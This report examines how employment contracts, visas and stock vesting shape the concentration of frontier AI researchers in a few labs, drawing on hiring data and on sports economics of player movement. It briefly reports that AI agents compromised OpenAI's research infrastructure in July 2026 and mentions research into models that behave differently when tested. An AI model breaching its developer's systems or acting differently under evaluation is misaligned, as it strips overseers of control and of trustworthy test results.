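# Labor mobility rules and the concentration of frontier AI researchers in a few companies

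## The researchers, their employers and the rules on changing jobs

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who build, test and study the most capable AI models. Most of them work for a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as do many of the people who study how to make these models safe. Employment contracts, immigration law and how companies pay their staff all affect how easily a researcher can move to another of these companies, a start-up, a university or a government body. This report examines how far these factors explain this concentration of researchers, and how the concentration affects outside oversight of the companies and the spread of safety practices between them.

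Three moves in the summer of 2026 illustrate the job changes at issue. In June Noam Shazeer, joint leader of Google's Gemini models and a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), left for OpenAI. He had been back at Google for less than two years after a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, a chatbot start-up he had helped to launch, Quartz (2026) reported. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. In late July Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and returned to OpenAI, a former employer. She gave her health as the reason for leaving, according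 to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Her new work is on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

### What the researchers do and what they need

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The boundary is hard to define because it moves as models improve. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year. Recruiters and journalists use "frontier" more loosely for whichever companies currently lead, and that usage is more useful for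 studying hiring. Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion and trains its own models, is a borderline case under this looser usage.

Capabilities researchers make AI models more powerful, and much of their work is running experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design a possible improvement, write tests to measure its effect, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour while the model trains, and add the ideas that work to the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. AI agents now do a good deal of the coding and troubleshooting, and OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

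Rival companies bid for the part of the research that people still do. According to Axios, a sought-after researcher brings judgment about which ideas are worth trying, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and which is hard to write down. A competitor that reads every paper a lab publishes may still not know which approaches the lab tried and dropped.

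Safety researchers work to understand, test or reduce the harm that AI models could do. One might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, another might look for signs that a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and a third might study a model's internal workings. Their skills overlap heavily with those of capabilities researchers. OpenAI includes catching "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, among the ordinary steps of improving a model. The two kinds of work differ in purpose, and one person can do both over a career or even in a week.

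Both groups need computing power long before a company trains the model it will eventually sell. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data and basic research. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Someone with a good idea and no computing budget therefore has little way of learning whether the idea works on a large model.

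Computing power is scarce even inside a rich company. In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough of Google's chips to fix the problem there, so he left and founded a start-up, Elorian. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), which includes Dai's account, also reports that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some of the people working on them gave up.

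Few universities can run experiments at the scale the companies can. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and Epoch AI identified none that came from academia. Academics can still do good work with small models, and a US government pilot programme has given some 900 research teams and educators access to shared resources.

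Computing power is also available outside the frontier labs. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Anna Goldie, who left Google DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, told the reporters that her start-up had obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered her to stay. Ricursive had raised $335 million. So money is more of an obstacle than who owns the machines. A well-funded start-up can overcome it, but a university department or small charity usually cannot.

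Access to unreleased models is harder to buy. A safety researcher who wants to know how a dangerous tendency arises has to examine the model during training, along with the data and methods that produced it. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, also helps, because refusals can hide what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. However, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with companies. Even so, access to a model's internals, source code and training data remains very limited.

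Researchers may face growing pressure to work inside frontier AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it has since moved safety work earlier in development and demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Outsiders who first get access to a model at release are too late to take part in most of that work. They can still study models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), and some former lab staff have built companies to study models' inner workings. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, is chief scientist of one of them, Goodfire.

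### Four things that stand between a researcher and a new job

Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred people have the experience to build a frontier model, though this is a rough guess. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares the market for them to a professional sports draft. In a draft, clubs take turns picking new players, who have little say. Elite AI researchers choose among bidders, so their market is closer to free agency, in which a player can sign with any club once a contract ends. How freely they can move depends on the terms of their current job.

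Ines, a hypothetical researcher, is a Brazilian citizen who works on training methods at a frontier lab in the United States. A rival lab wants to hire her.

A researcher's contract may contain a **non-compete clause**, which bars her from joining or founding a rival for a set time, such as a year, after she leaves. Whether the clause binds her depends on where she works. If it does, a rival that wants to hire her must wait or persuade her employer to release her, and after a year some of what she knows will be out of date. Some employers instead use garden leave, during which they keep paying her but she may not work for anyone.

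Ines also relies on an **H-1B visa** to work in the US. This is the country's main temporary visa for skilled workers, and an employer must sponsor it. The rival lab has immigration lawyers and can take over the sponsorship, but a start-up with four employees might struggle to do so. If Ines resigns before she has another sponsor, she risks losing her right to stay. The visa may therefore slow her down and also steer her towards the employers best able to handle the paperwork, which tend to be large.

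The **pay offer** determines which moves are worth the trouble and can outweigh the other obstacles, although it is not a rule like a visa condition. The rival offers Ines a higher salary and a grant of its stock. If the rival has not yet gone public, that stock might multiply in value when it does. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI for this reason. Her current employer can respond with money or something else she values, as Google did when it tried to keep Goldie by offering computing power.

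Finally, leaving could mean losing stock that Ines's employer has already granted her. Companies usually grant stock that becomes the worker's own in stages, a process called **vesting**, and a worker who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. If Ines was granted $4 million of stock that vests in equal parts over four years and she leaves after two, she loses $2 million. A rival with enough money can replace the loss with a grant of the same value, which is a form of buyout. The unvested stock then costs the rival $2 million and gives Ines no reason to stay. A university would not have the money to make such a grant.

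Vesting can also work in the researcher's favour. Fortune (2026) describes Google stock options that vest on an accelerated schedule, which the company adopted to stop competitors from poaching its researchers, and reports that Shazeer and Jumper both probably received them. Faster vesting makes a grant more attractive to someone with other offers. It also lets the researcher leave sooner with more of the grant, so the employer has to keep making new ones if it wants unvested options to discourage them from leaving. Investors in start-ups have a similar problem with founders, and Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) discusses Weng's departure alongside a suggestion that venture capitalists write stricter terms to keep founders from leaving.

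Sports economists have studied since 1956 how rules on the movement of scarce talent between rivals affect players and clubs, so their work is relevant to Ines's case. Their best-known claim, the invariance principle, is that rules on who owns the right to a player's services change the player's pay but not which club the player ends up at. At first sight, a researcher whose new employer pays to release her from her ties to the old one seems much like that player.

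### Moving often, ending up in few places, and whether it matters

News coverage of the "talent war" tends to conflate three questions: whether researchers change jobs often, whether they end up in a few companies, and whether either is bad.

Churn is how often researchers change employer, and concentration is the share of researchers who work for the few largest employers at a given time. Churn can be high without changing concentration. If two labs have a hundred researchers each, and every year thirty people leave each lab for the other, both labs still have a hundred researchers. Concentration can also rise while churn is low, for example if nobody moves between the labs but every year five academics join one of them and never go back.

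Over the summer, Shazeer and Jumper left one very large employer for two other leading labs. Their moves added to churn but didn't change the leading labs' combined share of researchers. They did affect the competitive balance between those labs, sports economists' term for how evenly talent, and so the chance of winning, is spread across a league's clubs. Weng's move from a start-up to OpenAI raised the big labs' share by one person. Talent moved the other way in August, when Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop, as Nolan reported.

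A departure to a start-up may not last, however. By The Next Web's count, 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had left by May 2026, before Weng did. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described a group of key employees who returned to OpenAI in January. A researcher who leaves a large lab to help found a company and comes back two years later has changed jobs twice but affected concentration only while away. Measuring how concentrated the field is therefore requires a count of who works where, which the talent-flow data are meant to provide, rather than a list of famous departures.

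Whether this mobility is good or bad depends on whose interests are considered and which researchers move. Turnover hurts the labs by interrupting projects, unsettling the colleagues who stay and making companies pay repeatedly for the same small group of people, as Axios points out. It can also lead to lawsuits. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. The freedom to move gives researchers better pay and a way out of a company whose conduct they object to. The effects on everyone else are mixed, because a researcher who changes labs may bring a better method of testing for dangerous behaviour, a faster way of training a more powerful model, or both.

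Concentration is just as hard to judge in the abstract. It gives safety researchers access to the unreleased models they need to study. But it may also leave governments, universities and independent testers short of people who understand those models well enough to check the companies' claims and who own no stock in the company they are checking.

A single rule can also affect churn and concentration differently. If Ines's non-compete clause delays her move to a rival big lab by a year, it reduces churn but doesn't change the share of researchers in the big labs. If she had instead planned to found a start-up or join a public testing institute that counted as a competitor, the same clause would have kept her in a big lab, leaving concentration higher than it would have been without the clause.

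## How concentrated frontier AI talent is

Nobody keeps a register of frontier AI researchers, so any estimate of how concentrated they are depends on whom the analyst counts and how. The size of the field ranges from a few hundred people under the narrowest definitions to more than a million under the broadest.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is headcount share, a company's researchers divided by all the researchers in the field. But companies mostly publish figures for their whole staff. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but many of the new jobs are probably in sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings, up from 17% a year earlier,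 and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. OpenAI plans to grow from about 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, with hiring in sales and product development as well as research, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

Comparisons with Google are even harder because Epoch AI's database of AI companies counts everyone at OpenAI but only the main AI division at Google, whose support staff may work elsewhere in the company. By that count, OpenAI and Anthropic still had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. Even a perfect count of researchers would give a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher such as Noam Shazeer.

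The Herfindahl-Hirschman index combines all the companies' shares into one number. Economists calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. A single employer with the whole field scores 10,000, and five equal employers score 2,000. If five firms have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the researchers, the index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

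Squaring gives large employers extra weight. The biggest firm here has 30% of the researchers but accounts for 40% of the index.

The index does not register churn. Suppose these five firms employ 1,000 researchers between them, and in one year half of each firm's staff leave for one of the other four:

| | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A (300 staff) | – | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 150 |
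| From B (250 staff) | 60 | – | 35 | 20 | 10 | 125 |
| From C (200 staff) | 40 | 35 | – | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| From D (150 staff) | 30 | 20 | 15 | – | 10 | 75 |
| From E (100 staff) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | 50 |
| Total arriving | 150 | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 500 |

If 500 researchers change employers but every firm gains as many people as it loses, the index stays at 2,250. It would also stay at 2,250 if A and B swapped shares, so that B had 30% and A had 25%.

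However, the index depends heavily on which researchers the analyst counts as part of the field. If the analyst adds another 1,000 researchers who each work for a different small employer, such as a start-up or a university group, the five firms' shares halve and the index drops to about 565, even though no researcher has changed employers.

Analysts often track which companies are gaining people with the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires in a period divided by the number who leave. This ratio does not show how large a company is or how many people it gains. For example, a lab of 1,000 that hires 200 people and loses 100 has a ratio of 2, while a lab of 100 that hires 110 and loses 5 has a ratio of 22, though both grow by about 100 people. The ratio also does not show whether the new hires came from rival labs or elsewhere, which matters for concentration.

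Another approach is to identify a small group of leading researchers and see who employs them. In *AI Moneyball*, Zeki Data (2025), a British company that sells data on technical workers, listed 2,000 people it expected to develop the next generation of frontier models. This kind of measure better reflects the loss of a few leading researchers. Axios covered the June departures of Shazeer and John Jumper as a serious loss for Google, but they would barely change a count of thousands of staff.

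Lists of star researchers are usually based on past achievement, which favours people who made their names some years ago and could publish their work. An employer's share of the stars is also a poor guide to what happens next. Zeki Data once predicted that Google's concentration of talent would "set the stage" for dominance in language models, but by August 2026 it was documenting Google's losses.

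### Researchers at ten companies

Zeki's August 2026 analysis, which Nolan reported, draws on public information and covers 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that AI labs give to both researchers and engineers. It left out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff. These exclusions keep sales teams from inflating company totals, but they may also leave out some of the most influential scientists, who often hold management posts.

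| Company | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering headcount | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023); about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so it is still gaining more researchers than it loses. The ratio alone cannot show whether more people are leaving or fewer are joining. Google merged its Google Brain team into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted the transferred staff as arrivals, the early figure is too high. The late figure covers a quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled its data.

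Anthropic's 22 to 1 ratio partly reflects its fast growth. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew in 2025 at the annual rates in the table, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Anthropic kept a larger share of its researchers, but the two companies' departure rates differ by less than their ratios do.

An earlier dataset, from the venture capital firm SignalFire, also puts Anthropic ahead. Anthropic kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios come from raw counts of moves, they exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because a larger company has more people who could leave. DeepMind's high retention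 rate also tempers the stories about its decline, since it kept most of its recent hires even though it lost more engineers to Anthropic than it gained from it in 2025.

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki recorded no steeper drop for a major lab in any region. These are shares of new hires, so DeepMind's share of the people already working in the region will have fallen more slowly. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI gained the most, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also named Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as competitors. Because several companies shared the gains, hiring in the region has probably become less concentrated.

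The number of specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, probably grew at DeepMind in the past 12 months, though they became a smaller part of the workforce. Zeki also found that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan calls a net loss of expertise. But about two people joined for every one who left. At that rate, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31 for every 100 departures.

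A similar caution applies to headcount. According to Zeki, hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If total headcount grew at a similar pace, DeepMind's 27% growth was enough to hold its share, and OpenAI and Anthropic gained share at the expense of other companies in the sample. This is only suggestive, because the sector figure measures hiring and the company figures measure staff.

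A sample of people at ten companies cannot show what share of the whole field those companies employ, because their combined share of the sample is always 100%. When a professor joins one of them, the sample grows by one but does not record the university's loss. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language article by Zhang (张) that draws on reporting by The Information, names several academics who made this move in 2026, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both went to Meta. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have joined labs on academic leave to stay in industry.

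Moves in the other direction, to start-ups, can also go uncounted. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. According to Hurd, founders tend to bring "some of their friends with them". A ten-company count can record these departures, but it cannot show how many researchers gather at a start-up outside the ten. Zeki's job categories also do not separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers.

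### AI workers in the wider economy

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked moves between 23,596 companies from 2010 to 2022. They used the data company Revelio Labs' database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They treated the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia as separate markets, assigned each company to one by its headquarters, and ignored moves between markets.

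To find AI workers, the study searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms and counted any job with at least one match. Terms such as "reinforcement learning" and "PyTorch" would pick out people who train models, but others, such as "semiconductor", "fraud detection", "robot" and "chatbot", would also pick out a chip designer, a bank analyst or someone who runs a customer-service tool. The study counted a move as an AI move if the worker left an AI job, whatever the new job was.

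The researchers then treated each year's moves as a network, with companies as points and the number of workers moving from one company to another as the strength of the link between them. They measured how central each company was with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. A company's score is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ PR(j) × w(j→i)/s(j),

where n is the number of companies, w(j→i) is the number of workers who moved from company j to company i, s(j) is the total number who left company j, and d is 0.85. In effect, each company passes most of its score on to the companies that hire its leavers. If a fifth of the AI workers who leave Alphabet go to one bank, the bank receives a fifth of what Alphabet passes on. Hiring from a central company therefore raises a score more than hiring the same number from an obscure one.

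AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every company hires the same number to nearly 1 when one company hires everyone, rose from 0.602 to 0.785. Other hiring was more concentrated throughout, with a Gini coefficient of around 0.885. Sparse early data may account for part of the rise in AI hiring concentration. In 2010, only eight companies in Southeast Asia hired any AI workers under this definition, and all eight hired the same number.

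Companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted a disproportionately large share of new ones. In the model Li and colleagues fitted, the number of new hires a company attracts is proportional to its past hires raised to some power. If that exponent were 1, a company with ten times a competitor's past hires would attract ten times as many new ones. They estimated exponents of 1.046 for AI workers in the United States and 0.965 for other workers there, so the same company would attract about 11 times as many new AI workers but about 9 times as many other workers. The model does not separate the effect of past hiring from that of other advantages, such as money, that a company may have had all along.

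The group of leading companies changed more from year to year for AI workers than for other workers. Li and colleagues defined the core of each network as the top tenth of companies by PageRank. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the AI core were still there the next year, compared with 90.5% of companies in the core for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%, and in Southeast Asia 32.0% and 79.8%. The researchers conclude that a small group of companies can take a growing share of talent while its membership changes.

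That conclusion has limited bearing on frontier labs, because the core is large. The American AI network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so the core, a tenth of the network, had roughly 225. Companies near the cut-off can drop out over a difference of a few hires, and the top five could remain very stable despite that turnover. In 2022 the top five in the United States were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the top ten also included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

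The study covers only publicly listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private, and moves from universities. It also stops in 2022, just as the commercial race to build large language models began, because the employment data include fewer moves after that.

### Why the definition changes the answer

Wang, Feng and Sun's *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) shows how large the broad population of AI workers is. They discarded 135,550 employee records because ambiguous abbreviations, such as "CV" for computer vision or curriculum vitae, had produced false matches. Those records were about 9.5% of the original sample, which implies that about 1.3 million remained. In their data, the companies that received the most AI workers in 2023 included IBM as well as Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet.

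Broad measures that cover 1.3 million AI workers are of little use for studying frontier researchers. If 1,000 people can lead the training of a frontier model, they are less than 0.1% of that population, and all of them could join the same lab with hardly any effect on the measures. The measures mostly track which large companies employ many programmers and data analysts, so Walmart can rank near the top without building frontier models. They are better suited to studying how AI skills spread through the economy.

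Narrow definitions have the opposite weakness. An analyst who identifies frontier researchers by their employer assumes the concentration the count is meant to test. Choosing researchers by their work, for example from a paper's author list, avoids this circularity. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind, according to Zeki. That is a large loss for one team, but protein researchers are not representative of the people who train language models.

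### Concentrating or changing hands

Talent is moving from one leading company to another. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These moves didn't change the four companies' combined share of talent, but they probably made the companies more equal in size, because Anthropic and OpenAI started out much smaller than DeepMind.

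The leading labs are probably also taking a larger share of the field, though the evidence for this is weaker. This can happen even as researchers become more evenly spread among those labs. Suppose DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began with 1,000, 200 and 100 researchers (invented figures) and grew for three years at the rates Zeki found. They would end with about 2,050, 1,530 and 1,600. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the three labs alone would fall from about 6,200 to 3,400, meaning their researchers would be much more evenly spread. But their combined staff would have quadrupled, so their share of the field would have risen unless the rest of it had grown at least as fast.

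Nobody has measured well whether the rest of the field has kept up. The professors' departures suggest that universities have not. Start-ups, however, spread researchers across more companies, and some of the 40% of DeepMind leavers who did not go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI have joined or founded one. A better test would follow a fixed group of researchers, chosen for their work rather than their employer, and record where each worked every year. Zeki's 2025 list of 2,000 people could be a starting point.

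## What sports economics says about rules on player movement

Professional baseball has a public record of where every player worked in every season for more than a century. Its rules on player movement changed during that time, so economists can compare the same labour market before and after each change. They have most studied the reserve clause, a contract term that gave a club a lasting right to a player's services, which the club could sell.

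Owners in the National League adopted the first version of the reserve clause in September 1879. Each club could reserve five players for the following season, and the owners said openly that they wanted to bring salaries down. *Competitive Balance in the Free Agent Era* (Gordon, 2020) describes how later owners extended the rule to everyone who signed a professional contract and made it permanent. By the 1950s, owners were instead defending the clause as a protection for poor clubs, arguing that without it rich clubs would sign all the good players, games would become predictable and spectators would stop paying to watch.

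### Rottenberg's argument

Rottenberg (1956), in *The Baseball Players' Labor Market*, rejected that defence. The reserve clause stopped players from selling their services to other clubs, but clubs could still sell them. A rich club could buy the contract of a poor club's best player, as the New York Yankees did in 1919 when they paid the Boston Red Sox $100,000 for Babe Ruth. If rich clubs could collect the best players in a free market, they could already do so under the clause. The Yankees won their league 22 times in the 36 years to 1956.

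Rottenberg argued that diminishing returns stop one club from buying all the good players. A club gains from another star only while the extra revenue he brings in (his marginal revenue product) exceeds his cost. A fifth excellent pitcher adds fewer wins than the first. Spectators also lose interest when they know who will win, so a club that is far too strong hurts its own ticket sales. These limits apply whether the club or the player owns the right to his services.

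Rottenberg concluded that baseball under the reserve clause distributed players "about as a free market would", a result known as the invariance principle. The clause did affect how players and owners divided the revenue. The principle does not imply that talent will be spread evenly. Clubs in big cities earn more from a good team, so they tend to have better players with or without the clause. The economist Gerald Scully gives the example of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who drew 3 million fans to their home games in 1990, while the Cleveland Indians drew 1.2 million.

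According to *Sports Economics at Fifty*, Rottenberg's article and a few later ones weakened the case for exempting sports leagues from competition law and supplied the arguments that later led to free agency.

### A worked example and the Coase theorem

Suppose a player would add $10 million a year to club A's revenue and $7 million to club B's, leaving aside a small basic salary that is the same everywhere. Both clubs want to make as much money as possible.

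If club B owns the right to the player's services, it gains $7 million by keeping him, so it will sell that right for any price above $7 million. Club A will pay up to $10 million. Any price in between leaves both clubs better off, so the player moves to A. If he is a free agent, B will bid up to $7 million for him, so A must pay him more than that.

| Who owns the right to the player's services | Where he plays | Who gets the money |
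|---|---|---|
| Club B | Club A | B receives between $7 million and $10 million from A |
| Club A | Club A | A keeps the full $10 million |
| The player | Club A | The player receives between $7 million and $10 million from A |

The reasoning closely resembles the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain at no cost, they will put a resource to its most valuable use no matter who owns it at the start. Ronald Coase developed the idea in a 1959 article on broadcast frequencies, three years after Rottenberg's article, and more fully in a 1960 article. Medema (2021), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, warns that the usual story of the theorem's origins is "myth-laden".

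Some economists treat Rottenberg's idea and Coase's as one. Market Power's *Rottenberg vs. Coase* (2004) compares textbook definitions of the two and finds the same essential principle in both. In *The Golden Anniversary of “The Baseball Players’ Labor Market”*, Fort (2005) objects that treating them as one relegates Rottenberg to a footnote and obscures a useful way of testing his claim. The sporting version, as Fort, Maxcy and Diehl (2016) define it in *Uncertainty by regulation*, is also broader because it covers the player draft as well as the reserve clause. Under this definition, a league of profit-maximising clubs would end up with the same allocation of talent with or without either rule.

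One of the example's strong assumptions is that bargaining costs little. If fees, angry fans and objections from the league made the sale cost $4 million, more than the $3 million gain from moving the player, B would keep him. As a free agent, he would still go to A if signing there involved few such costs. Such obstacles do arise. In 1976 baseball's commissioner, Bowie Kuhn, blocked the owner of the Oakland A's from selling several players. However, Hylan points out in *The Coase Theorem, free agency, and Major League Baseball* that bargaining costs need not change how often players move if those costs are about the same under both rules.

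The player's own preferences are a more serious problem. Suppose he would give up $4 million a year to stay with B, his home-town team. As a free agent, he would turn down A's $10 million and accept B's $7 million. Under the reserve clause, he would have to pay B as much as $3 million a year to stop the sale, which a player on a small salary could not afford. Owning the right to choose his team makes him rich enough to act on his preference, which economists call a wealth effect. Hylan cites Kirby Puckett, who reportedly refused a higher offer from Boston in 1992 to stay with the Minnesota Twins.

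### Measuring competitive balance

Economists cannot observe directly how evenly talent is spread over a league's clubs, so they usually judge competitive balance by the spread of results. Their standard measure is the Noll-Scully ratio:

ratio = standard deviation of clubs' win percentages ÷ (0.5/√N),

where N is the number of games each club plays. The bottom part is the spread that luck alone would produce if all the clubs were equally good and every game were a coin toss. For baseball's 162-game season it is 0.5/√162, or about 0.039. If the actual spread is 0.070, the ratio is 0.070/0.039, or about 1.8. With that spread, a club one standard deviation above average wins about 92 games. Among equal clubs, one that was lucky to the same degree would win about 87.

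Dividing the actual spread in win percentages by the spread expected from luck makes leagues with different schedules comparable. A National Football League (NFL) club plays only 17 games, so luck alone produces a spread of about 0.121. In *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues*, Davis, Ransom and colleagues (2026) calculated average ratios for 1967 to 2023 of 1.55 in the NFL, 1.81 in Major League Baseball, 1.98 in the National Hockey League (NHL) and 2.72 in the National Basketball Association (NBA).

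The ranking of the leagues depends heavily on the measure used. Davis and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of wins. By both measures, the NFL is the least balanced of the four leagues and baseball the most balanced, probably because neither measure corrects for the larger role of luck in a short season.

Each of the three measures covers only one season, so they cannot show whether the same clubs keep winning from year to year. Gordon therefore also calculates how closely a club's record in one season matches its record up to five years later.

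### Models of where talent goes

In 1971, El-Hodiri and Quirk's *An Economic Model of a Professional Sports League* gave a mathematical model of the problem Rottenberg had analysed in words. Each club in the model owns a stock of playing skill that wears out over time. The club can replenish it by drafting new players or buying contracts from other clubs. A club's chance of beating an opponent is its own skill divided by the two clubs' combined skill. Its home gate receipts rise as it becomes a moderate favourite, then fall once the result is too predictable.

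Sports economists have found that profit-seeking clubs will not end up equally strong if some cities can generate much more revenue than others. A star is worth more to a big-market club, so small-market clubs sell their stars. This happens even with a reserve clause and a draft, as long as clubs can sell player contracts for cash.

Later economists disagreed about whether sharing revenue would help, and a hypothetical two-club league shows why. Suppose the large-city club's first percentage point of wins is worth $1.2 million in ticket sales, and each further point is worth $10,000 less than the one before. The small-city club's first point is worth $800,000, and the value also falls by $10,000 with each further point.

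Rodney Fort and James Quirk's 1995 model is one of a group that assume a fixed supply of talent, so any talent one club gains, the other loses. Talent moves until another percentage point of wins is worth the same to both clubs. Suppose this happens when the large club wins 70% of games and the small one 30%, and an extra point is worth $500,000 to each. If the home club must then give the visitors 20% of its ticket money, a club that gains a point keeps only $400,000 of the extra $500,000 from its own ticket sales. It also loses $100,000 because its rival's ticket sales fall by $500,000 and it receives 20% of them. The extra point is now worth $300,000 to both clubs. Since the value of talent has fallen by the same amount for each, players' pay falls but the division of talent between the clubs stays the same.

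According to Davis and colleagues, Fort and Quirk reached this result for sharing gate revenue but not for sharing local television revenue. Television revenue varies much more with the size of a club's market, and Fort and Quirk thought sharing it was essential to distributing talent in the way that earns the league the most.

The economist John Vrooman applied similar logic to the pitcher CC Sabathia in Vanderbilt University's *Baseball Players Labor Market* (2016). Sabathia joined the Milwaukee Brewers in the middle of the 2008 season and signed with the New York Yankees that winter. Vrooman estimated that Sabathia was worth $11.5 million a season to Milwaukee and $23 million to the Yankees, because each extra spectator brought in about twice as much money in New York. He partly guessed the figures for revenue per spectator. Doubling the visiting clubs' share of revenue from 34% to 68%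 would have halved Sabathia's value to both clubs, but the Yankees could still have outbid Milwaukee.

Szymanski and Kesenne (2004), in *Competitive balance and gate revenue sharing in team sports*, concluded that under reasonable conditions more gate sharing makes the contest less even. In this kind of model, each club decides how much talent to hire while taking its rival's squad as given, and an extra player adds fewer wins to a club that already has most of the talent. In the invented league, the large club wins 60% of games. Another percentage point of wins is worth $600,000 to the large club and $400,000 to the small one, but an extra player adds more wins to the small club, so that player is worth the same to both.

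If the home club now gives up 20% of its ticket money, the large club's gain from another point falls from $600,000 to $400,000:

0.8 × $600,000 − 0.2 × $400,000 = $400,000.

The small club's gain falls from $400,000 to $200,000:

0.8 × $400,000 − 0.2 × $600,000 = $200,000.

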